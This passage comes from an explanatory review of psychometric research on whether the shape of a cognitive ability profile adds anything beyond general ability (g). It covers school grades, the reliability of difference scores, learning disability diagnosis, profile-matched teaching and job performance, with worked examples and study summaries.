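| General dominance or relative weights | 31.2 | 18.2 | – |
| Pratt's index | 42.8 | 6.7 | – |

Each row adds up to 49.4 points, apart from rounding. Relative weights give the index score 37 per cent of the credit, although it improves the forecast by only 0.4 points. The 37 per cent figure is therefore far too high as a measure of what a school would lose by ignoring the index.

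These weights also depend on which overlapping scores the researcher enters. Entering the same index score twice in the example would add no information, so R² would stay at 49.4 per cent. But the general dominance weight of the total would fall from 31.2 to 25.3 points, because the shared variance would be split among three predictors instead of two.

One set of German school data shows how the methods differ. In *The Great Debate*, Kell and Lang (2018) gave several researchers the test scores and grades of 219 pupils and young adults at middle, high and vocational schools and let each analyse them in their own way. Participants had taken three timed tests, which covered number series, verbal analogies and mentally unfolding shapes. The outcomes were grades in mathematics, German, English and sports.

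Wee analysed the data in two ways. The first was a structural equation model, which estimates unobserved abilities from the test scores. General ability strongly predicted general school performance, and the abilities specific to each test did not significantly improve the prediction of overall performance or of performance in any one subject. The second analysis used relative weights to divide the explained variance among the three separate test scores and a general score calculated from all 60 test items. It assigned 41 per cent of the explained variance in average grades to verbal reasoning and 20 per cent to general ability. Verbal reasoning also had the largest weight in all four subjects, including mathematics and sports. None of the differences between the weights was statistically significant, and all the scores together explained only 1.1 per cent of the variance in sports, so a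 large share of it means little.

The correlations in her paper can be used to check more directly whether the pattern of the three test scores helps predict average grades. A plain average of the tests would explain about 15.5 per cent of the variance in grades, and a regression that weights each test separately would explain about 16.2 per cent. The gain of 0.7 percentage points is about what two useless predictors would add by chance in a sample of 219. The relative weights gave verbal reasoning twice as much credit as general ability, even though the pattern of scores hardly improved the forecast. Researchers on job performance have also used relative weights to argue that specific abilities matter.

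### Estimating the abilities behind the scores

Structural equation models support the case for part scores better than relative weights do. These models treat an ability as an unobserved variable that influences several subtests. They separate the ability from measurement error and from whatever is specific to one subtest, and the researcher then estimates how strongly each ability influences achievement.

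Researchers commonly model g and the broad abilities in one of two ways. In a higher-order model, g influences the broad abilities, which influence the subtests. In a bifactor model, also called a nested-factors model, g influences every subtest directly, and each broad ability is a separate factor that influences only its own subtests. Kell and Lang describe the higher-order model as one of subordination and the nested model as one of breadth, and say that each calls for its own way of predicting outcomes. But researchers usually set the factors in a nested model to be uncorrelated, and Wee notes that such a model becomes equivalent to a higher-order one under certain proportionality constraints. Choosing the nested model does not by itself move credit from g to the specific abilities. Credit moved in Wee's second analysis because Wee let the general and specific scores overlap and then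 divided the overlap.

Timothy Keith, Matthew Reynolds and their colleagues have used higher-order models in many studies of achievement. *A Psychometric Network Analysis of CHC Intelligence Measures* (McGrew, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) summarises the results. General ability (g) strongly affects achievement, and part of this effect often runs through the broad abilities. Some broad abilities also have direct effects on particular school subjects beyond the effect of g. Jacqueline Caemmerer, with Keith, Reynolds and another colleague, published an analysis of this kind in 2018, using the fifth edition of the Wechsler children's scale and its companion achievement test.

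Credit is especially hard to assign when g affects an outcome through a broad ability. Suppose g influences verbal ability with a strength of 0.8, verbal ability influences reading with a strength of 0.7, and g has no other route to reading. If g is entered first, it explains 31 per cent of the variance in reading (0.8 × 0.7, squared), and verbal ability adds 18 percentage points. If verbal ability is entered first, it explains 49 per cent and g adds nothing. The first order estimates g's total effect on reading, while the second tests whether g has any effect beyond its influence on verbal ability. Raising g would raise reading, but knowing a child's g would not improve a prediction of the child's reading if we already knew the child's verbal ability exactly. So even a theorist who believes that g causes everything has no reason to treat verbal ability as redundant.

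Partly to deal with collinearity, Kranzler, Benson and Floyd (2015), in *Using estimated factor scores from a bifactor analysis*, fitted a bifactor model to the fourth edition of the Wechsler adult scale, calculated scores for g and four group factors, and entered all five into one regression together. The g score was the most important predictor of achievement in general, but verbal comprehension had an important effect of its own on reading, spelling and oral communication. They suggested that examiners could cautiously interpret both scores for high school students in these areas. Zaboski and colleagues made the same exception for comprehension-knowledge and reading. Here too, part of the effect may arise because the predictor and the outcome both draw on vocabulary.

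### Latent abilities and the scores an examiner holds

Models of latent (unobserved) abilities tend to find more predictive value in broad abilities than regressions on observed scores do, partly because of measurement error. Suppose 64 per cent of the variance in an index score reflects g, 20 per cent reflects a specific verbal ability unrelated to g, and 16 per cent is error, and that the specific verbal ability accounts for 9 per cent of the variance in reading. A latent-variable model that fits well would recover the 9 per cent. An examiner who knew the child's g exactly and also had the index score would gain only 5 percentage points of R², because the index score measures the specific ability with error. In practice the examiner has a total score rather than g, and that total already includes some of the specific verbal ability.

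Measurement error affects the results for g too. In Wee's structural model, general ability explained 44 per cent of the variance in general school performance, with both treated as latent variables. Four observed ability scores together explained 18.4 per cent of the variance in pupils' actual average grades. The 44 per cent is an estimate for variables free of measurement error, which actual scores and grades contain.

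A researcher who wants to know which abilities reading depends on should therefore use the latent results, as should a test publisher deciding which abilities to measure better. An examiner has to predict from a child's observed scores, which contain measurement error, so the observed-score regressions are the relevant evidence. The latent results still provide a useful target for test design. If a specific ability has a real effect of 9 points and the current index recovers 5 or fewer, a longer or purer test might recover more.

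### General ability as a cause or as a summary

The argument about credit stems from a disagreement about what g is. Spearman speculated that it was a kind of mental energy that the brain supplies to every task. If something like that exists, test scores correlate because it influences all of them, and there is a strong case for crediting it with the variance they share. McGrew and colleagues distinguish this theoretical g, a mechanism in the brain, from psychometric g, a factor calculated from test scores that everyone agrees exists. They argue that many studies of intelligence tests treat psychometric g as evidence of theoretical g.

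The positive manifold can arise without a single cause. If every test drew on 50 out of 100 independent mental processes, chosen at random, any two tests would share about 25 processes and correlate at about 0.5. In process overlap theory, the overlap is more structured, and most tests draw on the processes that control attention. In dynamic mutualism, abilities start out largely independent and help one another grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn from explanations, for example, and better reasoning makes it easier to infer what new words mean. On either account, g resembles the horsepower of a car engine, a comparison made by McGrew and colleagues. Horsepower is a useful number that results from many parts working together, but it is not itself a part of the engine.

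McFarland's *A single g factor is not necessary to simulate positive correlations* simulated test scores from several independent abilities that affected the tests in a consistent direction, to see whether the scores would correlate positively without a single g. *Evaluation of multidimensional models of WAIS IV subtest performance* reports that four independent general factors fitted the adult Wechsler scale better than one. One of the four had much larger loadings (stronger links to the subtests) than the others, but further simulations suggested that the statistical procedure might have produced this difference. Such results show that a single cause isn't necessary to explain positive correlations, but they don't rule one out.

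McGrew and colleagues replaced factors with a network, using scores from people aged 9 to 19 in the standardisation sample for the fourth edition of the Woodcock-Johnson cognitive tests. Each test is a node, and each link is the correlation between two tests after controlling for all the others. The tests grouped into the main broad abilities of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, and measures of working memory and attentional control seemed to be central. Schneider, a member of the team, had criticised commonality analysis in 2008, so someone can doubt that method without preferring total scores. The network has no g, so no rule can assign the shared variance to g first. Its links also have no direction, so the network can suggest which abilities influence others but can't show that they do.

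Whether g is a cause or a by-product does not change the forecast from a given set of scores. A regression prediction depends on the means, standard deviations and correlations of the scores, so theories that imply the same correlations lead to the same equation and the same errors. In the opening example, the verbal index adds 0.4 points to the total whether g is a property of the brain or a by-product of abilities that grow together. Critics of profile interpretation therefore do not need a causal g to defend their ΔR², and disproving one would not increase it.

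The theories do disagree about what happens when one ability improves. If g were the only link between abilities, coaching a child in vocabulary would raise the verbal index and the total, and would help with school tasks that need vocabulary, but should leave unrelated abilities unchanged. Under mutualism, the gain could spread to those abilities too. McGrew and colleagues say that attempts to raise g have largely failed, and they hope network models will identify better targets for intervention.

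Under mutualism, the shape of an early profile could also predict a later total score. If some abilities help the others grow more than the reverse, two seven-year-olds with the same total but opposite strengths might develop differently. Regressions using data from a single day cannot detect this, whatever order the predictors are entered in. Testing it would require measuring the same children repeatedly, with tests accurate enough to distinguish real strengths from measurement error.

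## Reliability and diagnosis: can one person's profile be trusted?

When an examiner tells parents that their daughter has a weakness in working memory, the claim is about one child, whereas the regressions in the last two sections describe groups. The claim is sound only if the weakness would show up again on another day, or on other tasks that need working memory. Part scores are usually similar when a person is retested, but a profile consists of the differences between part scores, and these contain more error than the scores do.

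### Why a difference is less reliable than the scores

The reliability of a score is the share of its variance that reflects real differences between people. The rest is measurement error. If two scores have the same variance, the reliability of the difference between them is

(average reliability − correlation between the scores) / (1 − correlation between the scores)

For two index scores with reliabilities of 0.90 that correlate at 0.70, this gives 0.20 / 0.30, or 0.67.

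Suppose two scores each have a variance of 1, with 0.90 real and 0.10 error, and correlate at 0.70. Subtracting one from the other removes the real variance they share, but their errors are unrelated, so they add up. The difference has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.70 = 0.60, of which 0.20 is error. Error therefore makes up a tenth of the variance in each score but a third of the variance in the difference. The error share of the difference grows as the scores become more highly correlated.

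| Correlation between the scores | Reliability of the difference if both scores have 0.90 | Reliability of the difference if both scores have 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Real index scores have reliabilities close to the first of these values. For the fifth edition of the Wechsler children's scale, *The effect of processing speed on academic fluency in children* gives reliabilities of 0.88 to 0.93, and correlations of 0.75 to 0.94 between two tests taken an average of 26 days apart.

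Suppose a child's verbal index is 15 points above her working memory index, and the two scores have the reliabilities and correlation of the worked example. An examiner would report this gap, because a gap of more than 13 points is statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. But the best estimate of the real gap is 15 × 0.67, or 10 points, with a 95 per cent range from about −1 to 21. Making several comparisons also raises the chance of a false positive. If a child's real profile is flat and the examiner compares each of five index scores with the child's average, the chance of at least one significant result is roughly one in five.

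### What a significant strength or weakness reflects

Even a reliable difference may not reflect the ability named on the score sheet. Peter de Jong, an education researcher at the University of Amsterdam, examined this for the Dutch version of the Wechsler scale's fifth edition in *The validity of WISC-V profiles of strengths and weaknesses* (2023). De Jong started from the publisher's factor model, in which g influences five broad abilities and each of these influences two subtests.

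He first split the variance of every subtest into four parts. To get the share due to g, he multiplied the subtest's loading on its broad ability by that ability's loading on g and squared the product. The broad ability's own share is the rest of the variance it explains. The error share is one minus the reliability in the test manual, and the remainder is skill specific to that task. In Similarities, where the child explains how two things are alike, g accounts for 39 per cent of the variance, verbal ability for 28, task-specific skill for 16 and error for 17. In Matrix Reasoning, where the child completes a visual pattern, fluid reasoning accounts for less than 4 per cent and task-specific skill for 39.

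De Jong then simulated a million children. The computer drew 26 independent values for each child: one for g, five for the broad abilities, ten for task-specific skills and ten for errors. Weighted sums of these values gave the ten subtest scores, and averages of subtests gave the five index scores and a general score. Subtracting the general score from each index score gave the differences that examiners read as strengths and weaknesses. Because de Jong had generated the underlying abilities, he could check what each difference reflected.

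| Index | Broad ability's share of the index score | Broad ability's share of the difference | Task-specific skills' share of the difference | Significant weaknesses with a matching weakness in the broad ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal comprehension | 33% | 48% | 21% | 67% |
| Visual-spatial | 17% | 30% | 25% | 55% |
| Fluid reasoning | 5% | 9% | 49% | 43% |
| Working memory | 21% | 30% | 35% | 59% |
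| Processing speed | 45% | 49% | 23% | 73% |

The last column uses the 5 per cent significance level. A matching weakness means that the child's broad ability was below average by at least the cut-off for the observed difference, about 0.7 standard deviations. Across strengths and weaknesses, at both the 5 and 1 per cent levels, the figures range from 40 to 74 per cent. Using the 1 per cent level hardly raised the chance that a difference was real, because it also made the cut-off for the underlying ability stricter.

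De Jong also reported that about 30 per cent of simulated children whose scores showed no significant weakness had a real weakness in the broad ability. A real weakness was therefore only 1.3 to 2.4 times as likely after a significant result as after a non-significant one. The 30 per cent looks too high. If the broad ability is normally distributed, only about 24 per cent of all children fall 0.7 standard deviations or more below the mean, and the share should be lower among those whose scores show no weakness. A significant result is therefore probably more informative than his ratios suggest. An examiner who relied on one would still be wrong about the broad ability in at least a quarter of cases, and in more than half of cases for fluid reasoning.

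The results for fluid reasoning depend partly on the factor model. In the American manual's model, fluid reasoning is indistinguishable from g, so little of it can remain in a score once g is removed. Several analysts, including Gary Canivez and Stefan Dombrowski, prefer a model that merges fluid reasoning with visual-spatial ability. De Jong kept the five-factor version because clinicians use the five index scores it supports. He also doubted that four factors would do much better, since those correlate highly too.

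A defender could also object to counting only the broad ability as real. This test measures working memory by having children repeat digits and remember pictures. These tasks probably draw on different memory systems, and a child's particular trouble with digits may matter at school. If weaknesses confined to task-specific skills also count, 59 to 81 per cent of significant weaknesses reflect something real. But the examiner then has to identify the specific skill, and nobody knows what it is for most subtests.

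*Cognitive profile analysis in school psychology* (2018), by Ryan McGill, Dombrowski and Canivez, reviews the wider literature. According to de Jong, it shows that broad abilities account on average for less than a quarter of the variance in index scores, with processing speed accounting for the most, at 18 to 52 per cent. He disagrees with part of what Canivez and others infer from such figures. He argues that a large share of g does not make an index score meaningless, because a vocabulary test measures vocabulary even if it also reflects g. He objects to interpreting the differences between index scores, because subtraction removes most of g and leaves a mixture that is hard to interpret.

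### Testing the same children twice

If a child's strengths and weaknesses are real and lasting, they should reappear when the child retakes the test a few years later. In 1992 McDermott, Fantuzzo, Glutting and colleagues checked this for the revised Wechsler scale in 303 randomly selected children and 189 children referred for special education. In both groups, the two testings agreed on a child's strengths and weaknesses at a rate near chance.

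The larger study, Watkins and Canivez's *Temporal Stability of WISC–III Subtest Composite* (2004), asked 2,000 randomly selected American school psychologists for scores from special education re-evaluations, and 145 sent usable or partly usable records. The final sample was 579 pupils who had taken the third edition of the children's scale twice, at ages of about 9 and 12. The researchers used Kaufman's published rules to class each pupil as strong, weak or average on 12 single subtests and 54 combinations of subtests. Textbooks give these combinations names such as "planning ability" or "mental alertness".

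Kappa measures agreement between two classifications. It is 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The median kappa was 0.02 for the single subtests and −0.01 for the combinations. Pupils had six or seven strengths and weaknesses at each testing, so an examiner would nearly always have found something to interpret, but mostly something different each time. Agreement was no better for the 66 pupils retested within two years than for the others.

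Kappa tends to be low for a cut-off score, because a child who moves from 12 points to 14 can change category. If a difference correlates at 0.5 from one testing to the next, and the rules class a tenth of children as strong and a tenth as weak, kappa would be only about 0.2. But cut-offs do not explain values near zero. In the same sample, kappa was 0.52 for whether a pupil's Full Scale IQ fell below 70, and about 0.50 for whether reading or mathematics scores fell below 85. Special education diagnoses agreed better, at 0.75 to 0.91, though the second evaluation team presumably knew the first diagnosis.

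The sample did not include pupils who had left special education, because they had no re-evaluation to report. Studies of newer tests have found similar results, though. In 2022 Watkins, Canivez and colleagues reported on 225 children at a neuropsychology clinic who had taken the fifth edition twice, 2.6 years apart on average. The Full Scale IQ and the verbal and visual-spatial index scores had retest correlations above 0.80. The differences between a child's scores were not stable, and unusually large differences at the first testing rarely appeared at the second.

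Results look better over six months, with broader scores and abler pupils. Breit, Scherrer and Preckel (2021), in *Temporal stability and change in manifest intelligence scores*, analysed 114 pupils in a gifted track at a German grammar school. They used an intelligence test designed for such pupils, with seven part scores, each based on many tasks. The part scores correlated at 0.79 on average between testings, and at 0.55 with one another. The formula for differences, extended to a whole profile, gives

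(0.79 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.53

This just passes the standard of 0.50 that the psychologists Gustav Lienert and Ulrich Raatz proposed for interpreting profiles. For individual strengths and weaknesses, kappa was lowest for verbal ability (0.23) and processing speed (0.25) and highest for creativity (0.58). These values are well above chance, but many pupils' strengths and weaknesses still changed within half a year.

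Gifted pupils differ less from one another in ability than pupils in general, which lowers retest correlations. When Breit and colleagues corrected for this, the average retest correlation rose to 0.87 and the reliability of the profile to 0.71. However, that calculation left the correlation between the part scores at 0.55, which would also be higher in a sample with a wider range of ability. If that correlation rose to 0.70, the profile's reliability would be 0.57.

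### How abilities can be stable while profiles are not

These findings seem to conflict with the largest review of how stable cognitive abilities are. *The Stability of Cognitive Abilities* (Breit, Scherrer and colleagues, 2024) combined 205 longitudinal studies with 87,408 participants and 1,288 retest correlations. Among people tested at age 20 and again five years later, the average correlation was 0.76. Stability was low before school age, rose quickly during childhood and stayed high from late adolescence into old age. General intelligence was the most stable ability, but many specific abilities were about as stable.

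A retest correlation of this kind shows whether people keep their rank among other people on one ability, while a profile compares a person's abilities with one another. Suppose two abilities each have a retest correlation of 0.76 and correlate at 0.60 with each other because both reflect g. If each person's g stayed the same over five years, g would account for 0.60 of each retest correlation. The remaining 0.16 would have to come from the part of each score unrelated to g, which makes up 0.40 of the variance. That part would therefore have a retest correlation of 0.16 / 0.40, or 0.40, and so would the difference between the two scores.

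If g had a retest correlation of 0.85, it would contribute only 0.51 to the ability's retest correlation, and the retest correlation of the difference would rise to about 0.63. A high retest correlation for working memory, for example, can therefore go with a wide range of stability in its difference from other abilities, so researchers have to measure that stability directly. Breit and colleagues treat it as a separate kind of stability and describe the evidence as tentative, with little stability in low-ability samples and moderate stability in high-ability ones.

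Many psychologists want a retest correlation of at least 0.80 before using a score to make a decision about an individual. In the meta-analysis, the predicted correlations for children reach that level only above age 7 and over short intervals, while those for adults can stay there for more than five years. Most profile interpretation involves schoolchildren, whose individual scores are still changing rank relative to their peers.

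### Can a profile identify a learning disability?

Learning disabilities are severe difficulties in reading, writing or mathematics that lack an obvious cause such as poor schooling. Clinicians long looked for a pattern of Wechsler scores that would reveal them, such as the ACID profile of low scores on Arithmetic, Coding, Information and Digit Span. In 1984 Kenneth Kavale and Steven Forness combined 94 studies of Wechsler scores among children with learning disabilities. They found no profile, regrouping of subtests or gap between verbal and non-verbal IQ that distinguished these children well enough to be useful in diagnosis.

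Groups of children with learning disabilities can nevertheless have a characteristic average profile. A 2017 Italian study of 1,049 diagnosed children, by Enrico Toffalini and colleagues, found that their working memory and processing speed were weaker on average than their verbal and visual reasoning. But the groups overlap so much that profiles are hard to use for diagnosis.

Suppose children with learning disabilities score, on average, half a standard deviation lower than other children on some difference between abilities. With 500 children in each group, that result would be highly statistically significant. Now suppose a psychologist flags any child who scores below a cut-off that only 10 per cent of children without a disability fall under. About 22 per cent of children with a disability would be flagged. In a school of 1,000 pupils, 80 of whom have a learning disability, the psychologist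 would flag 17 of the 80 along with 92 other pupils. Moving the cut-off would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. If one child with a disability and one without were picked at random, the child with the disability would have the lower score 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Actual tests of diagnostic profiles have produced figures in this range. In 2002, Watkins and colleagues examined the Learning Disability Index, which compares subtests that children with learning disabilities tend to find hard with subtests they tend to find easier. Among about 2,000 pupils with learning disabilities and the 2,200 children in the standardisation sample for the third edition, the index led to a correct decision 55 to 64 per cent of the time.

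Watkins and Canivez (2022) looked for profiles that earlier researchers might have missed, using latent profile analysis, which sorts people into groups with similar scores without knowing their diagnosis. They found no cognitive profile unique to students with learning disabilities on the fourth edition of the children's scale. This fits the regression results, in which the pattern of scores only modestly improves the prediction of reading and mathematics. If a weak verbal or working memory score contributes a little to reading trouble, many children with that weakness will read adequately, and many poor readers will not have it.

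### The defence: hypotheses and index-level methods

Defenders say that critics are attacking a method few experts now recommend. In their 2004 guide to the fourth edition, Flanagan and Kaufman dropped the interpretation of single subtests and told examiners to interpret index scores and other groups of subtests. They also advised comparing the child with others of the same age, not only with the child's own average, and considering how rare a difference is in the population. These changes answer much of the 1990 critique, but they answer de Jong's results less well because he tested differences between index scores and the child's general score.

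Defenders of profile analysis also point to Kaufman's rule that a strength or weakness is only a hypothesis until other evidence supports it. He wrote that a pattern supported in this way "becomes reliable by virtue of its cross-validation". Watkins and Canivez replied that research on clinical judgement contradicts this, and that psychologists are most prone to error when they combine many pieces of information informally.

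If an examiner finds a gap between two scores and measures both abilities again with different tests, the average of the two gaps is more reliable than either gap alone. If each gap has a reliability of 0.67, the average has a reliability of 0.80. Examiners who use Fiorello and Hale's cognitive hypothesis testing give follow-up tests of this sort. A teacher's remark that a child is forgetful is much weaker support, since most children are forgetful sometimes, and an examiner who already suspects poor working memory will find such remarks easily. De Jong points out that publishers' scoring reports list strengths and weaknesses automatically, which tempts examiners to explain a pattern after seeing it. He recommends that they begin with a hypothesis about the child's problem, although he doubts that the available difference scores are good enough to test it.

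Some defenders have turned the approach into explicit rules, known as patterns of strengths and weaknesses. Since 2006, US federal regulations have allowed schools to use such patterns when identifying specific learning disabilities. Hale and Fiorello's version, the concordance-discordance model, requires three things:

- a weakness in some school subject, such as reading;
- a weakness in a cognitive ability related to that subject;
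- a cognitive strength clearly above both weaknesses.

Flanagan and colleagues developed a related method based on the broad abilities of Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Their method also requires the child's overall ability to be at least roughly average. Jack Naglieri developed another such method.

Because the three methods have explicit rules, researchers can test them. In 2012 Karla Stuebing, Jack Fletcher and colleagues simulated children whose true abilities were known and applied each method's rules to test scores that contained measurement error. Only 1 to 2 per cent of the population met the criteria. Because so few did, the methods were nearly always right when they classified a child as not having a learning disability. But they missed many of the children who truly met the criteria, and most of the children they identified did not truly meet them.

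In 2016, Kranzler, Floyd, Benson and colleagues used real scores from the third edition of the Woodcock-Johnson to test whether a weakness in a relevant broad ability identified children with a weakness in the matching school subject, as Flanagan's approach implies. On average, 92 per cent of children without the academic weakness had no cognitive weakness, but only 21 per cent of children with the academic weakness had the cognitive one. Of the children with a cognitive weakness, 34 per cent were weak in the school subject.

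Flanagan and Joel Schneider replied that this was not their method. In their view, a cognitive weakness raises the risk of academic failure without guaranteeing it, and examiners consider it only after establishing that a child is struggling at school. The reply is partly fair, because a method meant to explain a known reading problem does not have to find poor readers in the general population. But the figures are still evidence against the explanation. If four in five struggling children have no weakness in the ability thought to matter, the method cannot explain most of these children's difficulties, and some of the rest will have a weakness unrelated to their difficulty.

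A 2014 study by Jeremy Miciak and colleagues comes closer to how profiles are meant to be used. The researchers applied two sets of rules for identifying learning disabilities, Hale and Fiorello's and Flanagan's, to 139 adolescents who still read poorly after extra teaching. The two methods seldom agreed on who had a learning disability, and the number each identified depended on the cut-off for low achievement. Pupils who met the criteria also differed little from the others on academic measures not used to classify them.

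### Does teaching matched to a profile work better?

Many examiners would accept a rough diagnosis if it led to better teaching. To show that it does, researchers have to randomly assign children with different profiles to different kinds of teaching, and find that each group learns more from the teaching chosen for it. Showing that a method helps children with weak working memory is not enough, because it may help everyone. Lee Cronbach and Richard Snow, who reviewed the early research in 1977, called the effect researchers need to find an aptitude-treatment interaction. They added that a long-term teaching plan must rest on aptitudes that stay the same for months or years. The retest studies give little reason to expect profiles to be that stable.

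In 2016 Matthew Burns and colleagues pooled 37 studies of academic interventions that researchers had chosen using neuropsychological or related test data. Interventions based on cognitive measures had an average effect of 0.17 standard deviations, or 2 to 3 points on an achievement scale with a standard deviation of 15. The effect was 0.43 for interventions based on reading fluency and 0.48 for those based on phonemic awareness, the ability to hear and manipulate the separate sounds in words. The studies differed in more than the kind of data used, so the comparison is indirect, but it supports testing the skill that a teacher intends to teach.

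A 2015 meta-analysis by Stuebing and colleagues tested whether cognitive scores predict which young children will benefit from extra reading lessons. Across 28 studies, these scores correlated at only 0.15 with later reading after controls for the children's initial reading, which corresponds to about 2 per cent of the variance. Schools already have children's reading scores, so this is the relevant figure for deciding whether to give a cognitive test as well.

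McGill, Dombrowski and Canivez concluded in their 2018 review that there was not enough evidence to justify using profile analysis for diagnosis or treatment planning, and that newer index-level methods shared many of the old subtest methods' problems. Isolated results point the other way. In 2014 Lynn Fuchs and colleagues randomly assigned fourth-graders who struggled with mathematics to two versions of a fractions programme that differed only in a few minutes of each lesson. Children with very weak working memory learned more when those minutes went to explaining ideas, and children with somewhat better working memory learned more from practice at speed. This is an aptitude-treatment interaction, but the researchers compared each child's working memory with that of other children, not with the child's own average, so a single part score would have been enough to choose the lesson.

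## Jobs, fields of study and careers

The shape of a cognitive profile has predicted which field people enter much better than how well they perform. Psychologists found that shape hardly mattered for performance among American military recruits, even though jobs differ more from one another than school subjects do. Most school subjects draw on vocabulary, reasoning and memory together, which favours a total score, whereas a mechanic, a translator and an accountant seem to need different abilities.

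### Not much more than g

The best-known studies used the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery, a multiple-choice test that the US military uses to decide who may enlist and to help assign recruits to jobs. Its ten subtests at the time ranged from word knowledge and arithmetic to electronics and car repair. *Differential Validity of a Differential Aptitude Test*, a technical report by Ree and Earles for the Air Force, examined how far general and specific ability predicted performance in military technical training. Their 1991 article on the subject covered 78,041 recruits in 82 training courses. Its subtitle, "Not much more than g", became the name for the view that specific abilities add little to predictions based on general ability, or g.

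Malcolm Ree and James Earles used principal components analysis to turn the ten subtests into ten uncorrelated weighted sums. They took the first sum, which captures as much of the variance in the subtests as any single sum can, as g, and the other nine as specific abilities. They then predicted each recruit's final grade in technical school from the first sum and checked how much the others improved the prediction. Edwards and DeYoung (2026), in *More than General Intelligence*, put the rise in R² at 0.01, while Wee gives about 0.02 as typical of this line of research.

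A training grade is a kind of school mark, so in 1994 Ree, Earles and Mark Teachout studied 1,036 airmen in seven jobs. Examiners had watched the airmen doing tasks from their jobs. General ability was again the best predictor of every performance measure, and the specific components again added about 0.02.

The recruits had all passed the ASVAB to get in, so their general scores predict less well, as they do among pupils of high IQ. Ree and his colleagues corrected for this statistically, so their figures estimate how well the tests would predict if the Air Force took everyone. Those are the right figures for deciding whom to enlist. Among people already enlisted, specific abilities would account for a larger share of the remaining predictive power.

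The choice of test also limited what the Air Force studies could find. According to a 2013 analysis by Fritz Drasgow, all but two ASVAB subtests loaded above 0.79 on a single general factor. Two subtests with loadings of 0.79 would correlate at about 0.62 through g alone, which leaves little room for profiles to differ in shape. The armed forces have since dropped the two exceptions from the battery. Kevin Murphy's *What can we learn from "Not much more than g"?* (2017) argues that the Air Force papers and similar work led to a premature decline in research on specific abilities at work.

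### Later estimates for job performance

Kell and Lang describe a revival of interest in specific abilities after the early 2000s, and their 2018 "great debate" issue was part of it. Much of the revival rests on relative weights, a different way of dividing the explained variance in performance among predictors. In 2010 Jonas Lang and colleagues applied this method to pooled German studies in which employees or trainees had taken the same test battery. General ability (g) accounted for only 11 to 29 per cent of the explained variance and was not always the most important predictor. Kell and Lang conclude from such results that specific abilities can matter more than g.

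In the conventional analysis of the same data, only one ability, related to visual processing, added noticeably to the prediction from general ability. Each of the others raised R² by less than 0.01. As with school grades, the relative weights overstate how much these abilities add beyond general ability.

The total score now seems to predict job performance less well than most textbooks used to claim. For decades, the standard figure for the correlation between general ability and overall job performance, corrected for measurement error and range restriction, was 0.51. Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found a corrected correlation of 0.22. General ability would then explain about 5 per cent of the variance in performance instead of 26 per cent. This leaves more variance for other measures to explain, but it does not make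 the shape of the profile more informative.

Nye, Ma and Wee (2022) make the strongest claim for specific abilities, in *Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*. They collected 896 correlations from 201 samples of workers and trainees, all tested since 1990. The studies had measured six broad abilities often enough to analyse: fluid reasoning, general knowledge, visual processing, processing speed, quantitative knowledge, and reading and writing. Nye and colleagues entered general ability first, as Ree and Earles had done, then added the six. R² rose by 0.16 for performance of the job's main tasks, by 0.33 for training performance and by 0.09 for helpful behaviour outside an employee's formal duties. These gains are many times larger than the Air Force gains.

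However, in the equations behind them, general ability has an oddly negative weight for task performance (−0.77). Of two employees with the same scores on the six broad abilities, the equation therefore predicts that the one with higher general ability will do worse. Nye and colleagues attribute the negative weight partly to overlap between the predictors, and a statistical adjustment for overlap moved it to about zero.

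The way they assembled the data may be a more serious problem. When a study calculated general ability from the same tests as the broad abilities, they left out its general score to avoid counting those tests twice. The correlations for general ability therefore come largely from different workers, jobs and measures of performance than those for broad abilities. Differences between the two sets of studies can then look like differences between the abilities. They found in a separate analysis that correlations with objective measures of performance, such as sales, were 0.14 higher than correlations with supervisors' ratings, but the regressions that produced the large gains did not adjust for this difference.

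The published correlations and weights are enough to calculate what a total made from the six broad abilities would have done.

| Predictors | R² for task performance | R² for training performance |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, measured separately | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Plain average of the six broad abilities | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| The six broad abilities, weighted separately | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| The six broad abilities and general ability | 0.20 | 0.45 |

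The average of the six scores would correlate at 0.92 with the separate measure of general ability, so the two should predict about equally well in the same group of workers. The average instead explains more than twice as much of the variance, most likely because the numbers come from different groups. Beyond what a total of the same six scores predicts, their pattern adds about 0.05 for task performance and 0.06 for training. These gains are close to the median of 0.06 in the Woodcock-Johnson regressions on schoolwork and larger than those Ree and Earles found.

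Nye and colleagues' explanation for the difference from the Air Force results is plausible at this smaller scale. In their structural equation model, the abilities least related to the general factor (general knowledge, visual processing and processing speed) tended to have the largest effects of their own. Apart from its two exceptions, the ASVAB measured few abilities of this kind.

### Matching the ability to the part of the job

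Supervisors usually give employees a single rating for their work as a whole, which hides any advantage that helps with only part of the job. Suppose a technician repairs equipment and writes reports. Mechanical ability has a weight of 0.4 in predicting repair performance and verbal ability has a weight of 0.1, and these weights are reversed for report writing. If each ability and each kind of performance has a variance of 1 and the abilities correlate at 0.5, the average of the two abilities explains 18.75 per cent of the variance in each kind of performance, and the pattern adds 2.25 percentage points. But if the supervisor's rating is the average of the two kinds of performance, both abilities have a weight of 0.25. The criterion pattern is then zero, so the profile's shape adds nothing to the prediction of the rating, although it helped to predict each part.

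Werner Wittmann and Heinz-Martin Süß generalized this reasoning into a principle they called Brunswik symmetry, after the psychologist Egon Brunswik. It holds that broad predictors should work best for broad outcomes and narrow predictors for narrow ones. On this view, specific abilities were bound to do poorly in studies that used them to predict overall job performance.

Language learning offers some of the best support. Daniel Stanhope and Eric Surface studied military personnel who were learning a foreign language for their jobs. A test of audiolinguistic ability (learning a language by ear) predicted their performance beyond the ASVAB's general score, but the ASVAB's own measures of specific abilities did not. *More than g* (2020) reports on 310 US Navy students who took a performance-based test that drew on visual processing, auditory processing and processing speed. The test raised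 R² by 0.08 to 0.10 over a separate measure of general ability, depending on the training outcome. But it also required physical coordination, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from mental abilities.

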